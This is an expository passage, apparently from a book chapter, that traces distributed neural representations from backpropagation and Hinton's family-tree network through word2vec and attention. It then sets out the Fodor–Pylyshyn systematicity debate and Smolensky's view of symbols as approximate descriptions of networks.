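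In a second test, which gave stronger evidence, they added random noise to every connection of the shared units, cutting accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. The damaged network then relearned the words much faster than it had first learned them at that level of accuracy. Words left out of the retraining also improved, although only shared weights connected them to the others. Keeping several copies of each unit could protect a localist network against lost units, but it would not restore words left out of retraining.

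### Learning the patterns

The chapter's argument depends on finding good patterns. Simple learning rules already existed for networks whose inputs connect directly to their outputs, because the desired activity of every output is known. Hidden units, which lie between input and output, are harder to train because nobody specifies when they should be active. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) described a procedure that works this out from the errors at the output. They noted that David Parker and Yann LeCun had independently found variants, and the procedure's history goes back further.

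One example is a network with one input unit, two hidden units, A and B, and one output unit. The input connects to A with a weight of 1 and to B with a weight of −1. A connects to the output with a weight of 1, and B with a weight of −1. When the input is 1, the output should also be 1.

1. **Run the network forwards.** Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, $x_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\,y_i$, and squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1 with $y_j = 1/(1+e^{-x_j})$. A receives 1 and has activity 0.731. B receives −1 and has activity 0.269. The output unit receives 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462, so its activity is 0.614.
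2. **Measure the error.** The formula is $E = \tfrac{1}{2}(y-d)^2$, where $d$ is the desired activity. Here it gives 0.075.
3. **Find how the error depends on the output unit's total input.** This is $(y-d)\,y(1-y)$, or −0.386 × 0.237 = −0.092. The minus sign means that a larger total would reduce the error.
4. **Find how it depends on each weight into the output unit.** Multiply −0.092 by the activity of the sending unit, which gives −0.067 for A's weight and −0.025 for B's.
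5. **Pass the signal back to the hidden units.** Multiply −0.092 by the weight that joins each hidden unit to the output. The result is −0.092 for A and +0.092 for B, so the error would fall if A were more active and B less. Multiplying by the slope of each unit's own curve, $y(1-y) = 0.197$, and by the input of 1, gives −0.018 and +0.018 for the two weights from the input.
6. **Change every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.** The rule is $\Delta w = -\varepsilon\,\partial E/\partial w$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the weights from the input become 1.018 and −1.018, and those to the output become 1.067 and −0.975.

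The output is now 0.628, a little closer to 1. Training repeats these steps over all the examples, thousands of times if necessary. The fifth step is new because it determines the direction in which a hidden unit should change when nobody has said what the unit is for. In a deeper network, this step repeats layer by layer, and a hidden unit that feeds several others adds up the signals coming back from them. The backward run takes about as much computation as the forward one.

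Rumelhart and colleagues used the procedure to train a network to detect whether a row of six on-or-off inputs is symmetrical about its middle, a task that requires hidden units. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows, the network had learned, without being given it, a solution that used two hidden units. Inputs at mirror positions had weights of equal size and opposite sign, so the weighted inputs from a symmetrical row always added up to zero. The three weights on each side were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so the weighted inputs from an unsymmetrical row never added up to zero.

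The procedure can get stuck at a set of weights that no small change improves, but Rumelhart and colleagues found that this rarely mattered and that adding a few connections usually prevented it. They also said the procedure was not a plausible account of learning in brains, because no known mechanism in the brain sends such error signals backwards through the connections.

### Two family trees

*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) put the idea to a harder test by examining whether backpropagation would find meaningful features that were not explicit in the data. The data came from the family trees of twelve English and twelve Italian people. The two trees had exactly the same shape, so each English person had an Italian counterpart. Together they contained 104 facts involving twelve relationships, such as father, wife and nephew. The network received a person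 and a relationship and had to identify the person or people who fit. Given Colin and *aunt*, for example, it should turn on the units for both Margaret and Jennifer.

Each person had one input unit, so every pair of people was equally similar at the input. These 24 units fed a group of only six, and the twelve relationship units fed another group of six. The two groups fed a middle layer of twelve units, then another layer of six, and finally 24 output units, one for each person. The design used narrow groups so that the network could not give each person a hidden unit and had to represent people as patterns of activity.

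Hinton trained the network twice, from different random starting weights, each time making 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts and holding back four. One network got all four held-back facts right and the other got three. An answer counted as right only if all 24 output units were on the correct side of 0.5, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. Simple association does not explain the result either, because in training the person in each held-back question had never appeared with the right answer and had often appeared with wrong ones.

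The six units for people learned recognisable features. One mainly distinguished English people from Italian. Most of the others ignored nationality, so counterparts in the two trees had nearly the same pattern, and whatever the network learned about one family helped with the other. A second unit encoded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. None of these features appeared in the input. Hinton was at first surprised that none of the units for people encoded a person's sex. He explained that each relationship word already fixes the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman), so knowing the first person's sex did not help. One of the six relationship units only predicted the sex of the answer.

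The network answers a question by adding up many small inferences about such features. Hinton called these micro-inferences. For example, if the first person is old and the relationship is "husband", the second person is probably old too. Each micro-inference applies to many facts.

The experiment shows only that this can happen. It tested the network on just four held-back facts, and family relationships are unusually regular. Hinton admitted that he had no general theory of which generalisations a set of examples justifies, so he could only show that the network's generalisations were sensible in a particular case. Without such a theory, nobody could infer from a success on family trees what would happen with a whole language.

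### Predicting the next word

That trial came in 2003. Language models of the time were mostly n-gram models, which estimate the next word by counting how often it followed the previous two or three words in a body of text. They treat words as unrelated symbols, so "cat" is no more like "dog" than like "of". With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are $10^{50}$ possible ten-word sequences, and almost none have ever occurred.

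Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, gave each word a vector of between 30 and 100 numbers. To predict a word, their network joined the vectors of the few words before it end to end and passed them through a layer of hidden units to produce a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Backpropagation adjusted the weights and the word vectors together. Training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" also raises the probability such a model gives to "A dog was running in a room", because corresponding words in the two sentences have similar vectors. Bengio and colleagues had first tried fixed word vectors, calculated from counts of which words occur near each other, but these did not work.

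They scored the models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On a varied collection of English texts of about 1.2 million words, the network scored 252 and the best n-gram model 312. On a larger collection of news stories, the scores were 109 and 117, after the network had trained for three weeks on 40 processors. The scores of 252 and 109 came from averaging the network's predictions with those of an ordinary n-gram model, because the two made different mistakes. Networks on their own scored between 268 and 310 on the first collection. The improvement was real but took a lot of computation, so anyone with more text and little computing power had good reason to keep using n-gram models.

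Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, reduced the computation needed to learn word vectors by leaving out the hidden layer, which accounted for most of it. Their method, known as word2vec, has two versions. One predicts a word from the average of the vectors of the four words before it and the four after it. The other, skip-gram, predicts the surrounding words from the word in the middle. The averaging version could learn good vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day.

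### King, man, woman

Word2vec became famous for its arithmetic. Mikolov and colleagues found that relations between words often corresponded to directions in the space of vectors, so that the step from "man" to "woman" was similar to the step from "king" to "queen". An invented example with two numbers for each word shows the method (real vectors have hundreds, and the individual numbers seldom mean anything by themselves):

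| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| king | (20, 5) |
| queen | (20, −5) |
| man | (5, 2) |
| woman | (5, −2) |

A program can answer "man is to king as woman is to what?" by computing king − man + woman. If king is the point (20, 5), man is (5, 2) and woman is (5, −2), the result is (20, 1). The program answers "queen", the word nearest that point.

But the nearest word in the table is "king", at a distance of 4, while "queen" is at 6. The program gets the right answer because Mikolov and colleagues excluded the three question words from the search, as they noted in parentheses. In one experiment in *Abelian Neural Networks* (2021), accuracy on the standard analogy test fell from 73.59% to 20.64% when the question words were allowed as answers.

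The exclusion matters because the words in a pair are usually already close together. When "apple" is excluded, "apples" is often the nearest word left, whatever one adds or subtracts. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016) therefore proposed comparing the method with a baseline that ignores two of the three question words and returns the nearest neighbour of the third. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) demonstrated the problem with the question "man is to apple as woman is to what?" The answer was "apples", and the pair man–woman, which has nothing to do with plurals, gave the right plural for 76% of the pairs in the plural category.

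The directions may still be real. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) points out that the test mixes up several things. A high score may mean that the step from France to Paris runs parallel to the step from China to Beijing, as people assumed, or only that Paris is near France. The original comparison between methods is also still somewhat informative. Mikolov and colleagues gave the same 19,544 questions to several kinds of network under the same conditions, and skip-gram correctly answered 55% of those about meaning and 59% of those about grammar, compared with 9% and 36% for an earlier recurrent network. Their results showed that training on prediction alone puts related words in orderly positions, but the test cannot measure how exact that order is.

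### Vectors that depend on context

Word2vec gives "bank" the same vector whether it means a lender or the side of a river. In a footnote to the 1986 family-tree paper, Hinton had already written that a process that turns word forms into meanings could not treat each word separately, because words such as "bank" are ambiguous and the rest of the sentence is needed to choose between their meanings.

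The transformer handles this with a mechanism called attention. Each word begins with a fixed vector, much as in word2vec. The network then calculates from each word's vector a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, using weights that it has learned. The query of one word is compared with the keys of the others, and the word collects their values in proportion to how well they match:

$$z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

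Here $d$ is the number of entries in each key, and the fraction turns the matches into shares that add up to 1. The network adds $z_i$ to the word's own vector. Suppose "bank" starts as (1, 1), "money" has the value (2, 0) and "river" has the value (0, 2). If "bank" gives "river" a share of one half, and the other words contribute nothing, its vector becomes (1, 2). In a sentence about money, giving "money" the same share makes it (2, 1) instead. A large model repeats this over dozens of layers, with many sets of queries and keys in each, so by the end the vector for "bank" may reflect all the preceding text.

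Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, point out that attention uses information at one position in a sequence to direct the network to another, much as a program looks up an address in memory. Such lookup is central to symbolic computing. Attention-based networks, which made distributed representations dominant, are therefore less purely associative than the networks of 1986.

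### A different idea of a concept

In a symbolic program, a programmer decides what a symbol stands for. Replacing the string "streptococcus" with "X17" throughout MYCIN would not have changed the program's advice. In a trained network, the content of a pattern comes from learning. Hinton wrote in Scientific American (1992) that hidden units are free to construct their own representations of the input. He suggested describing a unit by listing the people for whom it is active, which avoids the question of whether the network really understands what "old" means. On this account, a good unit divides people up in a way that makes the regularities easy to express. This explains what makes a unit useful, but it does not resolve Harnad's objection about the Chinese dictionary, which applies equally to vectors learned only from text.

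Distributed representations also replace identity with similarity as the basis for inference. Two symbols are either the same or different, and a rule either applies to a symbol or doesn't. In a 2015 review of deep learning in *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton treated this as the central difference between the two approaches. They wrote that in the logic-inspired tradition, the only relevant property of a symbol is whether it is identical to another symbol, and a system has to bind symbols to the variables in well-chosen rules before it can reason with them. A network instead uses big vectors and big tables of weights to make the quick, intuitive inferences that, in their view, underlie common sense. This directly addressed the problem that made expert systems fail. When a case falls just outside the rules, a rule-based program has no rule to apply, but a network can use the most similar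 cases it has learned.

Hinton went further in a lecture at Oxford in February 2024, where he presented the family-tree network as a tiny ancestor of today's language models. One old theory holds that a word's meaning is a set of features, and another that it consists in the word's relations to other words. He argued that the network had united the two theories because it learned the features from the relations. Large models do the same with many more features and more complicated interactions between them, and he thinks this is what understanding is, in people as well as machines. In Shanghai in July 2025, he compared words to Lego bricks with thousands of dimensions, which change shape to fit the bricks around them. The comparison describes attention well, but some people who accept everything he says about the mechanism reject his further claim that fitting vectors together amounts to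 understanding.

The third change concerns rules. MYCIN reached its conclusions by reading and applying rules, so deleting one could change its advice. The symmetry network always follows the rule "answer yes if the row reads the same in both directions", yet no part of it can be identified as a statement of the rule. On the distributed view, most of the rules that linguists and psychologists have proposed for the mind are like this. They describe what the system does, but the system does not use them, just as a planet does not use the equation that describes its path. The long argument over the English past tense is about whether one simple rule is of this kind.

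Griffiths and colleagues hold a version of this position that keeps a large role for the symbolic tradition. In their view, logic and grammar are good descriptions of the problems that minds have to solve, while neural networks better explain how minds solve them. They stress that language models learned from text and code that people produced with the help of symbolic systems. But the line between describing behavior and causing it is less clear than it looks. The mirrored weights in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 did not arise by chance, and a defender of symbols can say that they are how the network implements the rule.

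### Some units do stand for one thing

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers has argued since 2009 that proponents of the distributed view overstate their case. He pointed to recordings of single brain cells that respond to a very narrow range of things, including a cell in one patient that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to almost nothing else in the test. Critics replied that researchers can show a patient only a small sample of all possible pictures, so a cell that responds to one picture in a hundred may respond to many others that were never shown.

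Bowers's evidence from artificial networks is stronger. In 2014, he and his colleagues trained networks to keep several words active at once over the same set of units. If each word is a pattern over all the units, several patterns together make a blend that could also have come from other words. The networks learned units that stood for single letters and single words, and they learned more of these units when they had to keep more words active at once.

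This counts against the idea that learning always produces distributed codes. It is less surprising in light of the 1986 argument, in which Hinton and colleagues said that one unit per item may be reasonable if a large share of the items is present at the same time, and that coarse coding fails when items crowd together. A network can also represent a concept in more than the unit that responds selectively to it. In the family-tree network, one unit marked nationality almost exclusively, but each person was still a pattern over six units. Removing a unit shows what the network loses without it, which can differ between networks. Researchers now study this in large language models, where they have found many directions in the space of activity that respond to one recognisable thing and comparatively few single units that do.

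### Who did what to whom

Blending causes more trouble when the arrangement matters, because it brings back the binding problem. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that if the vector for a sentence is the sum of its word vectors, then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same vector. This is true for any choice of word vectors, because the order of addition doesn't affect the sum.

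Early connectionists knew about this problem. The family-tree network avoids it by having separate groups of units for the first person and the second, but Hinton pointed out a drawback. If John is represented by one pattern when he hits someone and by an unrelated pattern when someone divorces him, the network needs some way to identify both as John. Hinton proposed a standard pattern for each concept and a mechanism to translate between it and the patterns for particular roles, but the family-tree network did not include such a mechanism. Hinton and colleagues also suggested combining each item with its role to make a new pattern before adding the results together. Paul Smolensky later formalized this idea mathematically.

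Transformers also do more than add words up. They mark each word's position, and attention can move information selectively from one word to another. McCoy and colleagues tested whether trained networks keep track of roles as a result. They took a language model's internal vector for a phrase in which a clever doctor helped a lawyer, and edited it to move "clever" from the subject's adjective to the object's. The model then behaved as though the phrase had described the doctor helping the clever lawyer. They found the same kind of organisation in seven language models, none of them designed to have it. This is a good reply to the charge that vectors lose track of who did what, but it is awkward for the distributed view because the networks had learned something that looks a lot like the symbol structures that learned patterns were supposed to replace.

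## The argument that networks can only implement a symbol system

When trained networks turn out to contain something like symbol structures, one possible response is that they had to. The implementation view, which Fodor and Pylyshyn argued for in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), is that a network could think as people do only by running a symbol system, as a computer's circuits run a program.

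Fodor, a philosopher, and Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, were defending the language-of-thought hypothesis, which Fodor had set out in a 1975 book. According to this hypothesis, people think in an inner code that resembles a language, in that the meaning of an expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are arranged. Mental processes respond to the arrangement, so a single process can take any thought of the form "P and Q" and produce the thought P. The code isn't English, and an animal that never speaks could have one.

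### The argument step by step

1. Thought is productive, meaning that people can think an unlimited number of new thoughts. It is also systematic, so anyone who can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John.
2. Symbol structures explain this. The representation of "John loves Mary" contains representations of John, loving and Mary, and the same parts in another order make "Mary loves John".
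3. Networks do not explain it, because nothing about being a network rules out a mind that can think one of these thoughts and not the other.
4. A theory of how the mind represents things has to explain why minds are like this.
5. So networks describe, at best, how a brain builds a symbolic mind.

Productivity was the more contested half of the opening premise. Rumelhart and McClelland had denied that it was essential to human thought, pointing out that hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that such sentences overload memory, and that people easily follow other nested sentences, such as the nursery-rhyme line about the dog, the cat, the rat and the house that Jack built. But people produce only finitely many sentences, so the claim that they could produce infinitely many is an idealisation, which a connectionist may reject. Fodor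 and Pylyshyn therefore rested their case on systematicity, which can be shown with short sentences.

Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. A tourist might learn how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but a native speaker who can say one can always say the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn were also ready to bet that no animal could learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle but be unable to learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

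To show why networks leave this unexplained, they described two machines that infer A from "A and B". The symbolic machine finds an expression with "and" in the middle and writes down whatever is to the left, so it can do the same for any such expression. The network has one node labelled "A and B" and a link to another labelled "A". Only the label has parts, and the network would run the same way under any other labels. To infer A from "A and B and C", the network would need another node and another link. A network could make the inference with three items and fail with two, or make it only with premises it had acquired on a particular day.

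They thought that spreading each representation over many units would not help, since a pattern can have many pieces without any of them standing for John. They also thought it would not help to have separate units for John as lover and John as loved, which is close to how Hinton's family-tree network kept its two people apart. Those two units are no more related to each other than either is to a unit for "has a handle", so a mind could have one and lack the other.

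The final step of the argument gives connectionists a smaller role than they wanted. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that an ordinary computer is also a network through which electrical activity spreads, and that nobody concludes its programs consist of spreading activity. They attributed most of the claimed strengths of networks, such as speed and resistance to damage, to the hardware. A symbolic machine could also survive damage if its memory spread each symbol over a wide area.

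They also denied that the dispute was about whether the mind contains written rules. A symbolic machine can have its program wired in, so that it follows rules that are not written anywhere in it. Only the expressions it works on have to be explicit. So the symmetry-detecting network's lack of a written rule is not evidence against their view, though many connectionists had assumed it was. The correction is fair, but it removes one of the easier ways to test the symbolic view.

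### Four sentences

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) illustrate what the argument demands by imagining a collection of minds whose language has only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. If a is Ann, b is Bill and R is "sees", then bRa means that Bill sees Ann.

A mind could store these four sentences as a list of unanalysed items, each with its meaning. It would use all four perfectly, and a list is probably the most efficient method for so small a language. But if bRa were removed, the other three entries would work as before. Each entry can be present or absent, so the list theory permits all $2^4 = 16$ possible lists.

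The symbolic theory gives the mind names, a relation and a rule that xRy is a sentence whenever x and y are names. A mind that lacks b, the name for Bill, therefore has no sentences about Bill. Two names, a and b, give four possible sentences and 16 possible collections of those sentences, but the theory allows only four of the collections: all four sentences, aRa alone, bRb alone, or none. Ten names give 100 possible sentences and about $10^{30}$ possible collections, but the theory allows only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, one for each set of names the mind could have.

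If every mind anyone examines has all four sentences, both theories describe each mind correctly, but only the symbolic theory explains why no one has found a mind with only three. A test can show that one mind behaves systematically, but explaining systematicity means saying why minds of that kind always do. Goodale and Mascarenhas complain that recent work on training networks to recombine words presents good behaviour as an answer to the 1988 challenge, which was about explanation.

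Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated that connectionists might reply that brains contain only systematic networks, and asked what mechanism makes this so. Learning could be the mechanism in the toy language, where all the minds may have four sentences because they all grew up hearing four. But nobody hears more than a tiny fraction of the sentences of English, so learners have to fill the gaps, and the connectionist has to explain why they always fill them in the same way.

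The 1988 paper predicted that if minds were networks without structured representations, gaps in their abilities should "proliferate arbitrarily". This prediction has failed. Griffiths and colleagues observe that large language models don't seem so piecemeal. The models can combine topics unlikely to have appeared together in training, for instance by writing a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. A defender of the argument has to say either that these models have structured representations or that something else prevents such gaps.

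### How systematic people are

Some critics rejected the opening premise. The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote in 1991 that some animals can plainly think that a lion wants to eat them, though there is no reason to believe they can think that they want to eat the lion. Human language also has exceptions to the pattern. Fodor and Pylyshyn conceded that "kicked the bucket", meaning "died", is one, since knowing the words does not help with the meaning, and that nobody knew exactly how systematic languages are.

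*Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?* (Lupyan, 2023) cites a nonverbal task in which participants had to sort scenes by who was acting and who was acted on. About 40% failed to discover the distinction in the time allowed. Those who succeeded did better with new scenes that resembled the training scenes or contained a typical actor. If the mind had a slot for "the one who acts" that anything could fill, neither factor should matter much.

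This shows that people don't always use roles as neatly as a logician would, but not that anyone is unable to think the reversed thought, since failing to work out the point of a sorting task is a different failure. No one has found an ordinary adult who understands "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John", and the argument needs little more than that. Still, if systematicity comes in degrees, a mechanism that produces it only approximately might fit people better than one that guarantees it.

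### Symbolic minds with gaps

A second objection accepts that thought is systematic but denies that symbols explain it. A symbolic mind could have a lopsided rule, such as "if y is a name, then aRy is a sentence". It could then think that Ann sees Bill but not that Bill sees Ann, even though its thoughts have parts and its processes respond to their arrangement. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa developed this objection in *The Systematicity Arguments* (2003). He compared the case with the planets Mercury and Venus, which never appear far from the Sun. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy could account for this only with an assumption added for the purpose, whereas in Copernicus's astronomy it followed from the size of the planets' orbits. Aizawa concluded that symbolic and connectionist theories can likewise account for systematicity only by adding an assumption for the purpose.

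The usual defence is that symbolic minds are systematic by default. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that a rule with gaps has to divide the names into classes, so it is more complicated and needs a reason. This is plausible, but it replaces a claim about what symbol systems must do with one about which symbol systems are simplest. A connectionist may reply that the simplest network for some task is also systematic.

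Steven Phillips and William Wilson tried to remove the dependence on defaults with category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes things by the maps between them. They used a construction called a product. For the toy language, a product is a collection of sentences with two maps, one returning a sentence's first name and the other its second, such that exactly one sentence matches each choice of first and second names. The four-sentence language meets this condition. If bRa is missing, no sentence has b as its first name and a as its second, so the remaining three are not a product. A mind that forms its thoughts with products therefore cannot have that gap, however it stores them.

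The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't explain why minds use products rather than some asymmetric construction. The definition also applies to both strings of symbols and vectors, as long as both names can be recovered, so it is an odd way to defend symbols in particular.

### Whether the parts have to be there

The most influential replies addressed the claim that a whole must contain its parts. In 1990 the philosopher Tim van Gelder distinguished two kinds of compositionality. In the concatenative kind, as in written sentences, the parts are physically present in the whole. In the functional kind, reliable general procedures build the whole from the parts and recover the parts from it, but the whole need not physically contain them.

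One of his examples was the numbering that the logician Kurt Gödel invented for formulas. Let a be 1, b be 2 and R be 3, and use these as powers of the first three primes. Then

$$aRb = 2^1 \times 3^3 \times 5^2 = 1350, \qquad bRa = 2^2 \times 3^3 \times 5^1 = 540.$$

The symbols b, R and a don't appear in the number 540, but their codes, 2, 3 and 1, can be recovered from it. They are the exponents in its prime factorization, 2² × 3³ × 5¹, which is unique. Van Gelder argued that a network's vectors could have this kind of structure, and that Fodor and Pylyshyn had ruled out only networks that had neither this kind nor the kind in which the symbols themselves appear. The best-known proposal for such vectors was Smolensky's tensor products, which bind each item to its position by multiplication.

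David Chalmers added two points in the same year. He argued that Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network can implement a symbol system, and that such a network would have structured representations, so any argument that networks as such lack them must be wrong somewhere. He thought the mistake was to treat every node as an unstructured item. He also trained one network to compress sentences into vectors, and another to turn the vector for an active sentence into the vector for its passive without unpacking it. This answered the charge that networks cannot have processes that respond to structure.

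Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) gave the classicist reply to Smolensky in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, first published in 1990. They argued that whenever a brain contains a symbolic "John loves Mary", it also contains a "John", which can have effects. A tensor product does not contain its parts in this way. As a simple analogy, suppose that a network adds (3, 1) to (1, 2) and gets (4, 3). Its units now have activities 4 and 3, but adding (4, 0) to (0, 3) would give the same state. Fodor and McLaughlin argued that parts that exist only in a mathematical description cannot cause anything, so they cannot explain why minds are systematic. They also held that it was not enough to show that a network could be systematic, because systematicity is something like a law of psychology and a theory has to show why it must hold.

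The point about causes is the stronger of the two, but it depends on how the rest of the system uses the vector. A machine that counts how many times 5 divides 540 responds to the a in bRa, whether or not the number literally contains an a. In the experiment described earlier, researchers edited a language model's internal vector, and the model behaved as though "clever" had moved from the doctor to the lawyer. If changing one component of a vector changes behaviour just as moving a word would, that component is plausibly a cause. The point about necessity is weaker, because Aizawa's lopsided rules show that symbol structures alone don't make systematicity necessary either.

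*Systematicity redux*, a later restatement by McLaughlin, puts the challenge as a dilemma. Connectionism fails as a theory of the mind if it cannot explain systematicity, and it offers no alternative to a language of thought if it explains systematicity by implementing one. It is hard to say what counts as implementing. If every systematic network counts, no network could be evidence against the implementation view, and the view has little content. To avoid this, its defenders need a separate test, such as whether the parts of a complex symbol are physically present. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists half a dozen networks that their designers or others had offered as answers to the challenge, and notes that it was generally unclear whether they met it. Smolensky later described vectors that encode symbolic trees, but Fodor (1997) still did not accept the solution in *Connectionism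 and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*.

Implementing a language of thought might also be less of a defeat than connectionists feared. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* distinguishes implementing some language of thought from implementing one that symbolic researchers had already designed. A network that did only the first would show something new about what languages of thought can be like. Fodor himself fiercely criticized the symbolic programs that AI had produced, so he had no particular stake in their design.

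### The language of thought without systematicity

The best-known recent defence of the hypothesis barely uses the 1988 argument. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, accept that maps and mental images have structure too, and that the mind probably uses many formats. They identify a language of thought by six properties that they expect to occur together:

- The parts are discrete, so that deleting "square" from "pink square" leaves "pink" intact.
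- Roles are independent of what fills them.
- Predicates apply to arguments, as in "John smokes".
- There are logical operators such as "not" and "or".
- The mind can use the representations for automatic inference.
- The content is abstract, so that a symbol can stand for a bottle of no particular shape or colour.

Systematicity would be good evidence for such a format, but they do not require it. Tensor products do not meet their definition, because binding an item to a role this way does not preserve the item's identity.

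Much of their evidence comes from vision, where a language-like code seems least likely. People can follow several moving objects while the objects change colour, and even after forgetting their colours. They can remember whether a book was open and forget its colour, or the other way round. They also sometimes attach one object's feature to another. If the mind stored each object as a small picture, its features should fade together, so these results suggest that the mind uses separate symbols for the object and for each property.

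Other evidence comes from comparing models with people. Participants learned invented words such as "wudsy", which might mean the tallest object that is either blue or green. Models that learned from similarity to past examples matched them poorly, and models with a full set of logical operators and quantifiers (words like "all" and "some") matched them best. In another study, French adults, French kindergartners and unschooled adults of the Himba people of southern Africa looked for the odd shape in a group. A model that described each shape as a list of geometric properties predicted their performance better than the image-recognition networks of the time did. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues allow that newer networks may close this gap, so the result supports symbolic models but does not rule out networks.

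Several critics replied in the same issue. Attah and Machery argued that anyone who accepts many formats must show that the evidence for one does not fit the others equally well. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues answered that the memory results could have come out the other way, and that researchers had once thought people stored objects whole. Lupyan objected that the word-learning study used coloured shapes, which are easy to name, and that people do worse when the features are hard to name. Even adults find "one or the other but not both" difficult, which is odd if the mind has logical operators built in. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues attribute reasoning errors to how the mind manages its beliefs, not to the format. They may be right, but their explanation makes the format harder to test through reasoning.

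They also don't know why the six properties should occur together, though they suspect a common mechanism. If there is none, showing all six would be enough for a neural network to have a language of thought.

Chalmers (2023), in *The computational and the representational language-of-thought hypotheses*, thinks the defence misses the original dispute. He distinguishes the claim that mental representations have structure from Fodor's claim that thinking is computation on symbols. He accepts the first, rejects the second, and says Quilty-Dunn and colleagues defend only the first. They reply that combining representations into new ones is already a kind of computation, and that their experiments show people using such structures from moment to moment. But Chalmers's objection is about how much of thinking works this way. In his view, symbol-like combination and inference are only a tiny subset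 of the operations a network can perform on its vectors.

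## Symbols as an approximate description of vectors

If symbol-like steps are only a few of the things a network can do with its vectors, a description in symbols may fit some of what the network does and miss the rest. Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist with a background in physics, developed this idea in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), published the same year as Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. He compared symbolic models of the mind to Newtonian mechanics and network models to quantum mechanics. Newton's laws predict the path of a thrown ball very accurately, but they give wrong answers for the electrons inside it. Smolensky thought that rules and symbols likewise describe thinking accurately in some conditions but are never the underlying process.

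### Following a rule and seeming to follow one

A beginner in physics can recite Ohm's law (voltage equals current times resistance) and apply it step by step. Symbolic programs model this kind of thinking well. Smolensky's explanation was that societies write knowledge down as explicit rules so that different people, even inexperienced ones, can follow them and get the same result, and computers are built to follow such rules.

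Experts usually see an answer without consciously reciting rules. The symbolic tradition assumed that they still follow rules unconsciously. Smolensky proposed instead that intuition is the work of a network whose units stand for features finer than the concepts people have words for. A concept is then a pattern over many units. Exact laws govern the units, but the laws relating concepts are incomplete, informal or approximate. He therefore rejected the view that networks merely implement symbolic programs. If a symbolic program gave an exact and complete account of behaviour, a psychologist could ignore the network, as a programmer ignores transistors, but he thought no such program exists for intuition.

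Smolensky's main illustration was a small network, built with Mary Riley, that answered questions about one electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a certain resistor increases. Some units represented whether each quantity had gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Each of the others represented a combination of changes that the laws of circuits allow, so Ohm's law was spread over many units. The designers built this knowledge in, rather than having the network learn it. To answer a question, the network changed the values of its units hundreds of times, partly at random, until it settled. Clusters of these changes fixed the parts of the answer one after another, in essentially the same order as a rule-based program would have derived them. Smolensky had a proof that, given a properly posed question and unlimited time, the network always reaches the right answer.

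Under those conditions, an observer would conclude that the network contains Ohm's law. Other conditions give the opposite impression. If the question contains contradictory information, a program that reasons by strict logic can deduce anything from it, but the network settles on a state that satisfies as many of the circuit laws as possible, even if that means breaking Ohm's law. If the network has too little time, its answers get worse gradually.

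The comparison with physics depends on being able to say when the approximation holds. Physicists can calculate how large the error in Newton's mechanics will be. Smolensky could state the conditions for his circuit, a small network with hand-built knowledge, but he had nothing comparable for language. He wrote that it was far from clear whether networks had enough computational power for high-level thought, and that a substantial test of the approach was probably at least a decade away. John McCarthy had spent thirty years trying to state common sense in logic, but in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987) he called the idea of a level between symbols and neurons plausible enough to explore. He was even more interested in Smolensky's conjecture that the symbolic level is not self-sufficient where intuition matters.

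Smolensky also had to explain how a network could follow a rule consciously. He suggested that it could store the rule's wording as a pattern, like any other memory. When the situation matches the first half of an "if-then" rule, the network fills in the rest of the pattern and carries out the instruction. People can follow only one such rule at a time. Performing the task also trains the weights that connect the situation directly to the response, and eventually these produce the response before the network has recalled the rule. A symbolic description should therefore be nearly exact while a person is learning from instructions and only approximate after a year of practice. This was still a proposal in 1988, since most networks of the time could not follow verbal rules.

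### Coffee in a cup

Symbols describe intuition only roughly, in part because the parts of a pattern change with their surroundings. In a debate in 1984, Pylyshyn suggested finding a network's representation of coffee by subtracting its pattern for a cup without coffee from its pattern for a cup with coffee. Smolensky imagined the result using some crude features. The pattern for the full cup includes an upright container with a handle, a burnt smell, a hot liquid, a brown liquid with a flat top and curved sides, and a brown liquid touching porcelain. Subtraction removes the container and leaves the other features, which represent coffee as it appears in a cup. Starting with a can of coffee, or a man with coffee, would give a different pattern.

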